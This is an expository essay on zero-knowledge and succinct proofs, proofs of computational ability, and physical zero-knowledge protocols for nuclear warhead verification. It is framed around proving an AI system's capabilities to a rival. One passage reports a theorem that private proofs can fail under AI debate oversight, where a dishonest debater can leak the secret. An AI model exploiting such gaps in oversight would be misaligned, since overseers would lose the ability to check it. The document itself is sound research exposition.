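Schnorr's protocol proves only one kind of fact. A claim about a software flaw or an AI model requires a proof that a long computation produced a particular result, and such a proof would be of little use if the verifier had to repeat the computation. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (Micali, 2000) describes proofs that take substantially less time to check than the original computation took to run. SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge) have the same property.

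One common design works roughly as follows. The prover writes out the whole computation as a table with a row for every step, and encodes the table with so much redundancy that a single false step spoils a large share of the encoded entries. She commits to all the entries with a tree of hashes, which produces one short fingerprint. Hashing the fingerprint selects a few positions at random. She opens the entries at those positions, and the verifier checks that they are consistent. If the encoding mixes in random values, the opened entries reveal nothing about the secret input, so the proof is zero-knowledge.

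With a zkVM, or zero-knowledge virtual machine, programmers don't have to design a new proof for every claim. Its developers specify once what each instruction of a simple processor may do to the memory. A programmer then compiles an ordinary program for that processor, and the zkVM produces a proof that the program, run on some secret input, gave a certain public output. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the program. The verifier needs to read the program, because the proof can be valid even if the program's check is badly written, and needs to trust the proof software, which can also have flaws.

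The word "argument" in the acronym means that soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. In the hash-based designs, a prover who could find two inputs with the same hash could prove false statements. The colouring protocol has the opposite balance, since it is sound against any prover but its secrecy rests on an assumption. The difference rarely matters in practice, but it could when the prover claims to be extraordinarily good at mathematics, because a target that takes the claim seriously has reason to wonder whether the prover could break the hash function.

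### From one solution to an ability

A prover who knows an exponent, or one flaw in one program, may not be able to find others, since they may have been lucky or bought the secret from someone. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Computational Power* (Yung, 1990) starts with a story close to the coercer's problem, in which the US National Security Agency announces that it has an efficient algorithm for factoring large numbers, which would break much of the encryption in use. Cryptologists demand to see the algorithm, and the agency refuses because it is secret.

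In Yung's protocol, the verifier multiplies two large random primes and sends the product. He proves in zero knowledge that he knows the factors, and then the prover does the same. They repeat this with new numbers. A prover who could factor only half of such numbers would factor 20 in a row about once in a million attempts. If the test requires success on only three quarters of *k* numbers, Yung bounds her chance of passing at *e*<sup>−*k*/16</sup>, so about 220 numbers give the same confidence.

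The verifier's own proof stops him from misusing the session as the cheat with the third ball does. Yung gives the example of a customer who tests a decryption machine before buying it. Without such a proof, the customer could use the test to decrypt messages he wants to read. The prover does not need to know how her method works, because the protocol only requires her to be able to give it inputs and read its outputs. This would suit the owner of a trained AI model, who can run it but usually cannot explain how it reaches its answers.

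The protocol needs problems that the verifier can generate at random and prove he generated properly. Factoring is ideal, since multiplying primes is easy. Finding software flaws fits less well. The verifier could plant flaws in programs, but finding those may be weak evidence that the prover can find the flaws programmers make by accident.

Yung also assumes that the problem is hard for anyone without the special power. Bellare and Goldreich, in *Proving Computational Ability*, a paper they completed in 1992 and published in 2011, give a more general definition without this assumption. It fixes a set of problems, a rule for what counts as a solution, and a probability distribution *D* from which the problems come. A verifier's procedure is a proof of ability with error *κ* if it meets two conditions:

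- **Non-triviality:** some prover can make the verifier accept every time.
- **Validity:** there is an extractor that can use any sufficiently convincing prover as a tool for solving problems drawn from *D*. If a prover convinces the verifier with probability *p*, and *p* is greater than *κ*, the extractor needs on average at most

|*x*|<sup>*c*</sup> / (*p* − *κ*)

steps, where |*x*| is the length of the public input and *c* is a constant.

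Validity means that the extractor can solve the problems by using the behaviour of any prover who often passes the test. The bound lets the extractor take longer with a prover who passes less often. If *κ* is zero, it may take 500 times as long with a prover who passes once in a thousand tries as with one who passes half the time.

Ability can be defined in a weaker form, where the extractor has to solve any one of a series of random problems, or a strong form, where it has to solve the one problem it gets. Bellare and Goldreich illustrate both with functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. If the verifier sends one random string of *n* bits and the prover reverses the function on it, that proves the weaker ability. A stricter verifier sends 2*n* strings and accepts only if the prover reverses them all, which proves a strong ability to reverse at least one string in any random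 batch of 2*n*. A prover who can handle only a fixed half of all strings passes the single test half the time, but with *n* = 100 she passes the stricter one with a probability of 1 in 2<sup>200</sup>.

The definition does not require secrecy, and in both examples the prover hands over the solutions. A proof of knowledge can likewise disclose what the prover knows. To hide the solutions as well, the parties need something like Yung's extra steps.

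The definition also ties ability to the distribution *D*, a dependence that Bellare and Goldreich think is probably inevitable. A proof of knowledge is the special case in which *D* contains a single problem. A coercer would like *D* to cover everything its AI system might be asked to do to the rival, but nobody can sample from that distribution. The coercer can prove ability only on problems that somebody has written down, and the rival has to judge how far that ability extends to the tasks that were not written down.

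Success does not show where the ability comes from either. Bellare and Goldreich suggest that a party could use such a proof to show it has vast computing power, but someone with modest computers and a secret shortcut would pass the same test. Wojtowicz and DeDeo observe that all such proofs assume a link between what someone can visibly do and what they know, and that AI tools weaken this link in people. A state claiming an AI lead has the reverse problem, because a large team of human experts might have secretly solved the challenges.

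### What the proof leaves in the open

A zero-knowledge proof hides the witness but leaves the statement public. The simulator is given the statement, so the definition does not count anything in it as a leak. In the Schnorr example, the public number is 13, and revealing it is harmless. But in a proof about a software flaw, the statement may include the program's name, its version, and what the flaw lets an attacker do.

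A prover can keep some of this information secret by moving it from the public statement into the witness. "We can take over one of these 50 programs" is as checkable as a claim about one program and hides which program is vulnerable, but it makes the threat vaguer.

Reply times can also leak information. Goldreich and colleagues note that their model ignores how long each party takes to reply, and that in real applications a verifier might infer from the delay how much computing the other party did. A rival who times the answers to fresh problems could learn something about how fast the method is.

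The statement also needs a precise check, which is a program that accepts or rejects any proposed witness. "Our system is a generation ahead of yours" has no such check until both sides agree on a test, and the proof then covers only the result of that test.

Claims about the physical world are harder still to prove, because checking them requires a measurement. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, by Philippe, Barak and Glaser, defines a physical proof as zero-knowledge if every object with the claimed property would give the inspector the same distribution of observations, or one he cannot tell apart from it. This protects the warhead's owner. Mathematics can establish that the conclusion follows from the readings, but the inspector still needs someone to vouch for the readings before he can trust them, because an owner who supplies the instrument could have built a hidden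 switch into it.

### When the check needs an experiment or a judgment

Researchers have only recently learned how much of a burden this dependence imposes. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) study computations that have to consult an outside source, which they call an oracle. The oracle could be a laboratory test, a doctor's judgment or the web. In one of their examples, a company claims that its AI system has designed a molecule with certain properties. A possible partner wants evidence, but testing the molecule requires a sample, which would reveal its structure.

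Formally, a public computation *D* (unrelated to the distribution above) can query an oracle *f*, as can the prover and the verifier. The prover claims that some secret *w* makes *D* accept the public claim *x*. Earlier work showed that the verifier cannot in general check such claims much faster than by running the computation. Chiesa and colleagues drop the speed requirement and ask whether the verifier can check them without learning the secret, given time polynomial in the length of the computation.

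In general he cannot. They prove this in the random oracle model, in which *f* is a function chosen uniformly at random and then fixed. The result holds even if the protocol has to be sound only against cheating provers limited to polynomial computing time. It also holds if the protocol only has to be witness hiding, a much weaker property than zero knowledge that lets the verifier learn a good deal about the secret as long as he cannot recover all of it or find another that would also pass.

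The proof uses a computation that amounts to a huge table of random bits, with 2<sup>*m*</sup> rows and *m* columns. In the drug example, each row is a molecule, each column is a test, and a zero means that the molecule passed. The claim is that some row is all zeros, and the secret is which one. Someone who knows the row can check it with *m* queries, but each row is all zeros with probability 1/2<sup>*m*</sup>, so anyone else has almost no chance of finding it.

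Sometimes the table has no all-zero row and the claim is false. With *m* = 3, the chance of this is (7/8)<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.34, and it approaches 0.37 as the table grows. A cheating prover can then pick any row and send the messages that an honest prover would send if that row were all zeros. A verifier who never queries that row gets the same messages and oracle answers in both cases, so he must reach the same decision. But he should accept when the row is all zeros and reject when it is not. To get both cases right, he must query the secret row, and to do that he has to know which row it is.

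The theorem shows that, for large tables, the probabilities that the protocol rejects an honest prover, that it accepts a cheat, and that the verifier can recover a valid secret afterwards add up to at least 0.36. If the first two are 1 percent each, the verifier can recover a secret at least 34 percent of the time.

The impossibility also extends to debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems in which two of them argue opposite sides before a judge. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it. If only one knows it, the same argument applies as for a single verifier, with the other debater and the judge together taking the verifier's place.

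Chiesa and colleagues show only that at least one oracle computation has no private proof. The test results in their example are independent random bits, whereas real chemistry and power grids have structure that a cleverer protocol might exploit. Their model also assumes that anyone consulting the oracle sends it a query they can read. An inspector who watches a measurement on a covered object sends no such query, so the theorem alone does not rule out physical protocols for warheads.

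This problem can be avoided if the oracle signs its answers. A digital signature lets the holder of a secret key mark a message so that anyone with the matching public key can verify the mark, and nobody without the secret key can forge it. The oracle returns each answer with a signature on both the query and the answer. The prover runs the computation, collects the signed answers, and keeps the record private. She then proves in zero knowledge that she holds a secret and a record in which the computation accepts and every signature is valid. Checking the record needs no further access to the oracle, so this is an ordinary statement of the kind that Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson covered.

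The construction's cryptographic assumptions are modest. It needs a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output, even with access to the signed oracle, and secure signatures can be built from such a function. The theorem also requires that the oracle's answers are not too long and that valid queries can be recognised efficiently. An honest prover always succeeds, a cheating prover with polynomial computing time succeeds with negligible probability, and the proof is zero-knowledge even against a cheating verifier. Verification time grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length, and the verifier contacts the oracle just once, to get the public key.

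The demanding assumption concerns the signer, who sees every query and so may see the secret itself. Chiesa and colleagues state that the signer must sign only correct answers and keep the key and the queries private. They suggest a laboratory as the signer for experiments, the doctor for medical judgments, and trusted hardware for databases and models. The paper is dated 2 October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

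For a state that claims it can black out a rival's power grid, the natural oracle is the grid itself, which the rival runs. The rival would see the attack if it signed the answers, but it would have no reason to believe answers that the prover signed from its own copy of the grid. The construction therefore works only with a signer that the prover trusts to keep the attack secret and the rival trusts to report the answers truthfully.

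## Laboratory evidence: comparing warheads with preloaded neutron detectors

Since the 1990s, arms-control researchers have been trying to build a machine that two rival states would both trust to examine a nuclear warhead. Such a machine would have the same role as the trusted signer in Chiesa and colleagues' construction. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, proposed a way to verify warheads without a trusted machine. A Princeton group later tested the measurement on blocks of metal.

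Nuclear arms agreements between the United States and Russia have limited deployed strategic weapons, and inspectors can check those limits by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage or awaiting dismantling would require inspections of the warheads themselves, because the host (the state that owns them) might offer a fake for dismantling and keep the real one. The inspector therefore wants to know what is inside the container, but the host doesn't want him to learn anything new about the design.

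### Information barriers and why both sides distrust them

An information barrier measures a warhead's radiation, analyses the data out of sight, and shows the inspector a green or red light. The analysis may be an attribute test, which checks agreed properties, such as whether the item contains more than a certain mass of plutonium, or a template test, which compares the item with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Glaser, Barak and Goldston presented the 2012 version of their idea in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. They point out that the host knows an attribute test's thresholds, and therefore knows exactly which fakes will pass. They prefer templates for treaties that would cut arsenals deeply.

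The host worries that the barrier will leak what it measures, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to give a passing result. In their 2015 paper on protocol design, Philippe and colleagues report that people who work on barriers usually expect the host to supply them. The host can then satisfy itself fairly easily that the barrier won't leak, but the inspector has to check a complicated device on the host's premises, perhaps with the host's tools.

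*Resolving the Information Barrier Dilemma* describes hardware Trojans, malicious changes to a chip that even a careful check could miss (Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control*, workshop proceedings, 2014). A manufacturer can make one by altering the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts, and an inspector who compared the chip's wiring with its blueprint would find nothing wrong. The Trojan might act only at a certain temperature, and the inspector generally can't examine the device after the measurement because it has handled secret data. According to the paper, a joint British and Norwegian project has shown that strong information barriers are possible, but it is doubtful that any barrier would convince two truly sceptical states.

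Philippe and colleagues suggest reversing the roles. The inspector would supply the barrier, and the host would run it, commit to the results without showing them, and then keep the barrier. The host could take it apart or repeat the inspection as often as it liked, and would release the results once it was satisfied. A dishonest inspector could still have built the barrier to test for something other than the agreed property, so that green meant, say, "more than four kilograms", and the host would have to discover this through its own tests.

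### The marble game

Glaser, Barak and Goldston avoid the problem by never recording the secret measurement. They explain the idea with marbles. A host wants to prove that two cups hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. Suppose it is 37. Out of the inspector's sight, the host puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets, to bring each total to 100. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket, and then counts 100 marbles in each. He would have counted 100 whatever number the cups held, so he learns only that they match.

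If one cup held 37 marbles and the other 30, the host could prepare buckets of 63 and 70. But half the time the inspector would pair each cup with the wrong bucket and count 107 marbles in one and 93 in the other.

For warheads, neutrons replace the marbles, and an array of neutron detectors replaces each bucket. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, a paper from 2013, set out the procedure, which for one reference warhead and one inspected item runs roughly as follows:

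1. The two sides agree on a total count, which is what each detector would record with nothing in the neutron beam.
2. The inspector announces how he wants the containers turned and where he wants detectors.
3. The host knows the design, so it can predict how many neutrons each detector will record behind the warhead. It secretly preloads each detector with the difference between that number and the agreed total. It prepares one set of detectors for each item.
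4. The inspector chooses which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the inspected item.
5. A neutron source irradiates both items, and the two sides count the result. A genuine item brings every detector up to the agreed total, apart from random variation.

The preload is like a photographic negative of the warhead. Anyone who saw it could subtract it from the agreed total and recover the image, so the host has to guard it as closely as the design. After a successful inspection, the detectors contain nothing secret, so the inspector can examine them freely, which an information barrier would not allow.

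The 2012 version used a random mask, much as Schnorr's protocol does. Each pair of detectors would start from the same random number and discard any overflow, so each final reading would look random and only the difference between the two would be informative. No such detector existed, whereas the preload method needs only a detector that can hold a count and add to it.

### Why the preload needs its own noise

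Neutrons arrive at random, so repeated counts vary even when nothing has changed. The standard deviation is the square root of the average count. For a total of 5,000, it is about 71, or 1.4 percent. A fake that shifted one detector's count by 50 would usually go unnoticed in a single reading. Raising the total to 20,000 would reduce the standard deviation to 0.7 percent of the total, but would take four times the exposure.

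This randomness could reveal the secret. Suppose a detector behind the warhead records 3,000 neutrons on average, and the host preloads it with exactly 2,000. The total averages the intended 5,000, but only the 3,000 vary, so the spread is about 55 instead of 71. After a few dozen readings, the inspector could estimate the spread, square it, and get roughly 3,000. He would then know how much the warhead blocks at that position, and by doing this at enough positions he would get its image.

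The host therefore has to preload a random number that averages 2,000 and has a spread of about 45. The variances of independent counts add, so the total has a variance of 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 and the correct spread of 71. The whole distribution is also correct, because random arrivals follow a Poisson distribution and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. The inspector could have generated the same kind of numbers on a computer, so the simulator argument for zero-knowledge proofs also applies to this physical measurement. A host that preloads its detectors with a neutron source gets this randomness automatically.

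The preload adds noise, which makes fakes harder to spot. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a 2015 talk by Glaser and Goldston at Los Alamos National Laboratory, includes a simulated bare plutonium sphere that would give about 1,540 counts per detector, with a spread of 39. The agreed total for that test is 10,000 counts, with a spread of 100, so a change in the plutonium has to shift the count about two and a half times as far as it would without the preload to stand out.

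### Catching a host that matches its fakes

If the host tests a fake warhead with an honest preload, the image will be uneven. The host has a better chance with a second preload that fits the fake, as with the buckets of 63 and 70. But half the time the inspector will pair the preloads with the wrong warheads, which reveals the fake. The host's chance of passing five rounds is 1/32, so the inspector catches the cheating about 97 percent of the time.

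Cheating also puts the host's secrets at risk, because a mismatch leaves an image that may contain information about the real design. John Finney, an outside physicist at University College London, called this a "nice twist" in Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*.

Rounds take time, but the parties can test many items together. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) calculate a cheating host's odds with ten items, one of them the reference. If the host submits one fake and one preload that matches it, random assignment pairs the two one time in ten, and the fake goes undetected. Nine fakes with nine matching preloads have the same chance, since the host only needs the one honest preload to be assigned to the reference. A cheating host would presumably choose nine.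 With five fakes, the chance falls to 1 in 252, because only one of the 252 ways to assign five false preloads among ten items is right.

A measurement can also fail to detect a mismatch. If that happens 10 percent of the time, a host with nine fakes escapes detection with probability at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A second round lowers this to below 4 percent and brings the total to 20 measurements. Comparing each of the nine warheads with the reference separately, five times over, would take 90 measurements to reach similar confidence.

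### What the simulations found

The designers first tested the method in a computer simulation. They modelled the British Test Object, a ball 19 centimetres across that laboratories use to calibrate imaging systems for nuclear weapons. It has concentric layers of polystyrene, tungsten, aluminium, graphite and steel, and contains no nuclear material. The simulation used a beam of 14-MeV neutrons, which have enough energy to pass through heavy metal, and 367 detectors to form the image.

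In the 2013 paper, Glaser and colleagues replaced all the tungsten with lead and set the agreed total at 1,000. They set the threshold so that 5 percent of genuine items would fail by chance. With 60 to 65 detectors, their best test missed the fake less than 1 percent of the time. The 2014 simulations used a total of 5,000 and added a smaller diversion, in which 543 grams, about 7 percent of the tungsten, was removed from one part of the outer tungsten ring. According to Physics World, the designers found that the technique should reveal both removal and replacement, even at fairly small neutron doses.

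Small substitutions are harder to detect because the replacement material also blocks neutrons. The INMM paper estimates that a 95 percent chance of detecting lead in place of 7 percent of the tungsten may require a total count of 32,000. It calls this figure conservative because the estimate ignores side detectors, which would pick up scattered neutrons and, in a real warhead, neutrons from fission.

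In practice, a cheater might also swap one isotope for another without changing the shape. Neutrons of 14 MeV are not well suited to detecting such a swap because they are about as likely to split uranium-238 as uranium-235. The Princeton group has studied slower neutrons for this purpose, and Goldston lists other variants in *Zero-Knowlege Protocol for Nuclear Verification of Arms Reduction Treaties*, including some that use nuclear resonances.

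### The experiment with metal cubes

The Princeton group's detectors are glass tubes of gel containing thousands of tiny droplets of a fluorocarbon, heated beyond its boiling point but still liquid. When a fast neutron hits a droplet hard enough, the droplet turns into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in place, so a tube can enter the inspection with preloaded bubbles and gain more there. About ten minutes under pressure turns the bubbles back into droplets. The tubes contain no electronics that either side could tamper with.

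Two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium represented the parts of a warhead. Steel stops 44 percent of 14-MeV neutrons, while the same thickness of aluminium stops 27 percent. The cubes sat under an aluminium hood, and a row of seven detectors recorded the neutrons that got through.

*Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2015) describes the first run, which used only 154 bubbles in total, with a spread of about 8 percent. That was enough to detect three large changes to the pattern of cubes, but the group had to average five inspections to detect that one steel cube had been replaced with aluminium. When a tube held more bubbles, some hid others in the photographs that the counting software used.

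For the 2016 paper, Philippe and colleagues ran each test ten times and added the counts, which gave an effective total of 1,191 and a spread of about 3 percent. They compared five items with the preload for the reference pattern. Their test statistic sums the squared deviations of the seven detectors, each divided by its expected variance, so a genuine item should score about 7.

| Inspected item | Score | Chance that a genuine item scores at least this high |
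|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 6.6 | 47 percent |
| Pattern reversed left to right | 453 | below 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| One steel cube added | 133 | below 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | 3 × 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3 percent |

The last item fails if the parties agree to reject any result that a genuine item would produce less than 5 percent of the time, but passes if they set the threshold at 1 percent. In a treaty covering 1,000 genuine warheads, the 5 percent threshold would flag about 50 of them on the first test, though retesting would clear most of these. Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion or repeated testing for changes as small as the one in the last item.

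The experiment is good evidence that preloading works with real detectors and real noise. It is weaker evidence of how often the method would miss a fake, since each row of the table is a single combined result. The experiment used one orientation and one beam energy, and the items contained no nuclear material. All five items were measured with the preload for the reference pattern, so the experiment did not test a host that matches its preloads to its fakes, and the odds against such a host still come from calculation.

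### What the Sandia panel found

On 3 September 2014, a few months after the *Nature* article, a panel of specialists in radiation detection, cryptography and arms control met at Sandia National Laboratories in Albuquerque for a tabletop exercise on the protocol. All were from Sandia except Duncan MacArthur of Los Alamos, who had also taken part in an exercise in which the designers invited others to attack their scheme. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) gives the results.

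The panel's favorite feature was that the inspector chooses the pairings at the last minute. In most schemes the host controls the whole measurement to protect its secrets, so the inspector has little reason to trust the result. Choosing the pairings gives him some reason to trust it, even if he can't examine the equipment first. The panel thought this could be useful with other kinds of detector too.

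The main risk it identified was accidental leaks. If a container is slightly out of position, every edge inside the warhead shows up as a line with too many counts on one side and too few on the other. If the neutron source runs for too short a time, part of the preload remains visible, and if it doesn't run at all, the inspector sees the entire preload. Even small errors matter if they recur. With a total of 5,000 counts, a bias of 10 is undetectable in one reading, but the average of 800 readings has a spread of only 2.5, a quarter of the bias. An inspector who kept records over the life of a treaty could gradually build up an image.

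Repetition also takes far longer than it does on a computer. Marleau and colleagues expected each measurement to take from tens of minutes to hours, and thought it unlikely that inspectors would make many more than a few tens per warhead. They noted that an inspector would want to see the equipment reject a fake before trusting it, but any rejection exposes part of the preload. Without such a test, the inspector could not rule out that all the containers were empty and all the preloads flat.

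The designers had already suggested one remedy in the 2013 paper, which was for the host to shuffle the detectors before anyone counts them, so that the inspector sees how many counts are wrong but not where. The Sandia panel proposed much the same thing but warned that the overall variation might still reveal something.

In their 2015 talk, Glaser and Goldston offered another remedy, one that applies the idea of a commitment to physical evidence. After the exposure, someone photographs the detectors but leaves the film undeveloped. The host then examines the detectors in private and releases them if it finds no trace of an image. The inspector compares them with the film to check that the host has not altered them. This protects an honest host from its own mistakes, but the panel had already pointed out that a host allowed to withhold results could cheat by blaming every failed round on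 a misaligned container and releasing only the rounds it passed. The parties would need to limit how many rounds the host could withhold.

The 2016 protocol deals with some of the other points. Each side monitors the neutron source with its own instrument, which makes a short exposure easier to notice. The inspector can also choose used detectors, have the host clear the bubbles, and expose them again to check that they work. This tests the detectors, but it doesn't show the complete system rejecting a false warhead. In a 2020 follow-up, *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, the inspector makes the detectors himself. Before handing them over, he shines a laser into each from randomly chosen positions and angles and keeps the responses as a private fingerprint so he can recognise the detectors later. The host can X-ray the detectors and cut up a random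 sample.

A cryptographic verifier assumes that the prover wants to pass. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, the conference version of the review, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues note that a host might occasionally fail a test on purpose, as a threat or to keep others guessing. They cite Saddam Hussein's statement that he wanted his neighbours to think he had nuclear weapons. Better instruments would not solve this problem. Other governments may also want proof that the host and the inspector haven't staged the result together, which a record of the ball game could not have given them.

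### The template problem

If every item passes, the inspector knows only that they all match. They could all be identical warheads, identical fakes or, as the Sandia panel put it, the equivalent of an empty container. The random choice of preloads does not distinguish between these cases, because a host whose items are all the same needs only one kind of preload and cannot mismatch them. The inspector must therefore know from some other source that at least one item is genuine.

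The designers acknowledge in a note in the 2012 paper that the template method assumes someone has already confirmed the template as authentic, and their 2015 talk says the method needs "golden warheads". They suggest taking the reference from a deployed missile that the inspector picks at random. This seems reasonable, since a state that relies on its missiles for deterrence would take a serious risk by putting fakes on them. But the Sandia panel pointed out that a host could install a fake on a deployed missile in advance so that an inspector would find it there.

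The panel also suggested making this harder by having the inspector choose several warheads from a large missile field and use the protocol to compare them with one another. If five warheads all match, they are either all genuine or all fake. For even a 50 percent chance that all five were fakes of the same kind, the host would need to have put such fakes on about 87 percent of its missiles, which would largely disarm it. The panel listed this as a topic for research and did not develop the details.

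The inspector then has to be sure that the reference warhead stays genuine. He needs to track it from the missile to the inspection site and keep it under seal, and the protocol requires the physical warhead to be present for every comparison. The Sandia panel asked whether a better protocol could compare today's warhead with the reference as it was on the day the treaty began. That would remove the need to guard the reference for years, but the panel did not know whether such a protocol was possible. When Princeton University (2016) announced the results with the cubes, it still listed obtaining and confirming the reference warhead and irradiating real warheads safely as open questions.

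Even with a trustworthy reference, inspectors can't tell whether the host has warheads it hasn't declared. Glaser and Goldston call this problem very important but leave it outside the scope of their work.

The template problem is worse for a coercer than for a party to a treaty. An inspector visiting a nuclear power already believes that it has warheads, and he can look for a genuine one on its missiles. A state that claims a new way of breaking into power grids has no comparable reference to offer, because its rival doubts that even one genuine example exists.

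## Laboratory evidence: hiding a warhead's design with nuclear resonances

The Princeton experiments used fast neutrons, which are poor at detecting a swap of isotopes. A host could therefore replace a warhead's weapons-grade plutonium with reactor-grade plutonium, which is easier to get, and might still pass the test. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has developed methods that distinguish isotopes by their resonances, which are narrow bands of energy at which the nuclei of one isotope absorb far more radiation than at neighbouring energies. Resonances would reveal a lot about what a warhead is made of, so the host puts material of its own in the beam and the inspector sees only the combined effect.

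### How a foil encrypts a warhead

In nuclear resonance fluorescence, a nucleus absorbs a photon of the right energy and then emits one. The MIT method uses this twice:

1. A machine fires electrons into metal, which gives off X-rays with a broad range of energies.
2. The X-rays pass through the warhead, where each isotope removes photons at its own resonances.
3. The remaining photons hit a foil that contains the same isotopes, in amounts that only the host knows. The foil absorbs some of the photons and emits others in their place.
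4. Detectors record the photons from the foil. Thick lead keeps them from seeing the warhead directly.

The more of an isotope the warhead contains, the weaker the foil's signal at that isotope's energies.

Suppose a warhead contains isotopes A and B, and the beam has 1,000 photons at the energy of each. The warhead lets through 50 percent of the photons at A's energy and 80 percent at B's. For every 100 photons that reach it, the foil sends 20 to the detectors at A's energy and 10 at B's. The detectors record 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 100 photons for A and 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 80 for B. A heavier warhead that let through 25 and 40 percent would give the same counts if its foil sent twice the share of photons to the detectors. The inspector has two counts and four unknowns, so he can't tell the two warheads apart.

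He can still compare two warheads if the foil stays in place. The foil then affects both measurements in the same way, so equal counts mean that both warheads let through the same share of photons. If the host had replaced isotope A with lead, which has no resonance there, the warhead might let through 80 percent and the count for A would rise from 100 to 160.

The encryption would fail if the inspector learned the foil's contribution, because he could then work out the warhead's. In the same example, the detectors would record 200 and 100 with nothing in the beam, which would reveal the foil's contribution. The host therefore can't let the inspector use the foil with an empty beam or with an object whose composition the inspector knows.

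Real isotopes also have several resonances each. Suppose A has a second one, half as strong. The lighter warhead would let through 71 percent of the photons there and its foil would send on 10 percent of those, for a count of 1,000 × 0.71 × 0.1 = 71. The heavier warhead and its foil would give 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 100. The inspector could then distinguish two cases that gave the same count at the first resonance. To prevent this, the designers have the host add plates of warhead material, of secret thickness, between the X-ray source and the warhead. The inspector can then work out at most the total for the warhead and the plates.

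### What the simulation and the experiment found

*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method and tested it by computer simulation. MIT News reported that the team modelled a Soviet warhead from the Black Sea experiments of 1989. In the simulation, a pair of 21-second measurements detected a standard set of fakes. Slides by Danagoulian give a difference of 107 standard deviations when uranium-238 replaced the weapons-grade plutonium, and 14.6 when a lower grade of plutonium did. A difference of more than 5 would arise by chance less than once in a million comparisons.

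In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017) built the apparatus and tested it on mock objects. The "genuine" object was about 3 millimetres of depleted uranium between two sheets of polyethylene, which represented the explosives. The fake replaced the uranium with lead of the same mass per unit area, to within 1 percent, so an ordinary X-ray image would probably not have shown the difference. They also tested a thicker pair, and a fake in which lead replaced only half of the uranium.

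The fakes made entirely with lead differed from the genuine objects by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations, and the half-lead fake by 4.6. When the group measured the thinner genuine object again the next day, the result differed from the first by 1.7 standard deviations, mainly because the beam had changed slightly. An alarm threshold of 3 standard deviations would have given the right answer every time, but a threshold of 5 would have missed the half-lead fake. One repeat measurement of a genuine object is too few to estimate reliably how often genuine warheads would fail the test.

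Measuring each object took about an hour. A real warhead would take much longer, because it is thicker and because uranium-235 and plutonium-239 have weaker resonances than the uranium-238 in the experiment. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that, for the hardest design they considered, detecting lead in place of the plutonium would take about 13,000 times the exposure used in the experiment. A dedicated facility costing about $5 million, with a beam 200 times as strong and 30 detectors instead of three, could do it in about five hours per orientation. For one uranium design, it would need 15 to 20 minutes. Nobody has tested these estimates on a real warhead.

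The 2016 paper described the encryption as provably secure. Vavrek and his co-authors are more cautious and say the method is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the mixed spectrum rather than only a pass or fail. They left out the extra plates to get a stronger signal, so their experiment detected fakes but lacked the full protection against leaks. They also call for a thorough analysis of what the spectrum between the resonances might reveal.

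### A mask that cancels the shape

Nuclei also have resonances for neutrons, at energies of a few electronvolts, roughly a millionth of the energy of the Princeton neutrons. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so their energies can be calculated from their arrival times. A 5-electronvolt neutron travels five metres in about 161 millionths of a second, while a 1-electronvolt neutron takes about 360 millionths.

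*Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2018) proposes using such neutrons to image the pit, the hollow plutonium sphere at the centre of the weapon. To hide the pit's shape, the host places a mask in the beam that is thick where the pit is thin. For example, where a neutron would cross 1 centimetre of plutonium, the mask might add 4 centimetres, and where it would cross 3, the mask would add 2. Every neutron then crosses 5 centimetres in total, as if the object were a flat plate. A pit of a different shape would not match the mask and would leave a visible image.

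The mask does not hide the pit's composition, so the host adds a flat plate of plutonium whose grade the inspector does not know. In a preprint of the paper, Hecla and Danagoulian (2017) give three combinations of pit and plate that would produce the same spectrum. The pit and mask together are 5 centimetres thick, and the plate is 2 centimetres thick.

| Plutonium-239 in pit and mask | Plutonium-239 in plate | Average |
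|---|---|---|
| 93.5 percent | 40.6 percent | 78.4 percent |
| 78.4 percent | 78.4 percent | 78.4 percent |
| 70.6 percent | 98.0 percent | 78.4 percent |

The inspector learns the average, but the pit could be anywhere from about 70 to 93 percent plutonium-239. A thicker plate would widen the range.

In the simulations, 100,000 neutrons were enough to detect reactor-grade plutonium with 5 standard deviations of confidence, and at that count the image of a genuine pit looked the same as that of a flat plate. Hecla and Danagoulian estimate that a compact accelerator could supply that many neutrons in about 12 seconds. The simulations assumed an idealised detector, and a real host would have to align the pit and the mask precisely. Pits of the same design also vary slightly, by amounts that governments do not publish. If the test is too strict, a genuine pit could fail and leave an image of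 the difference.

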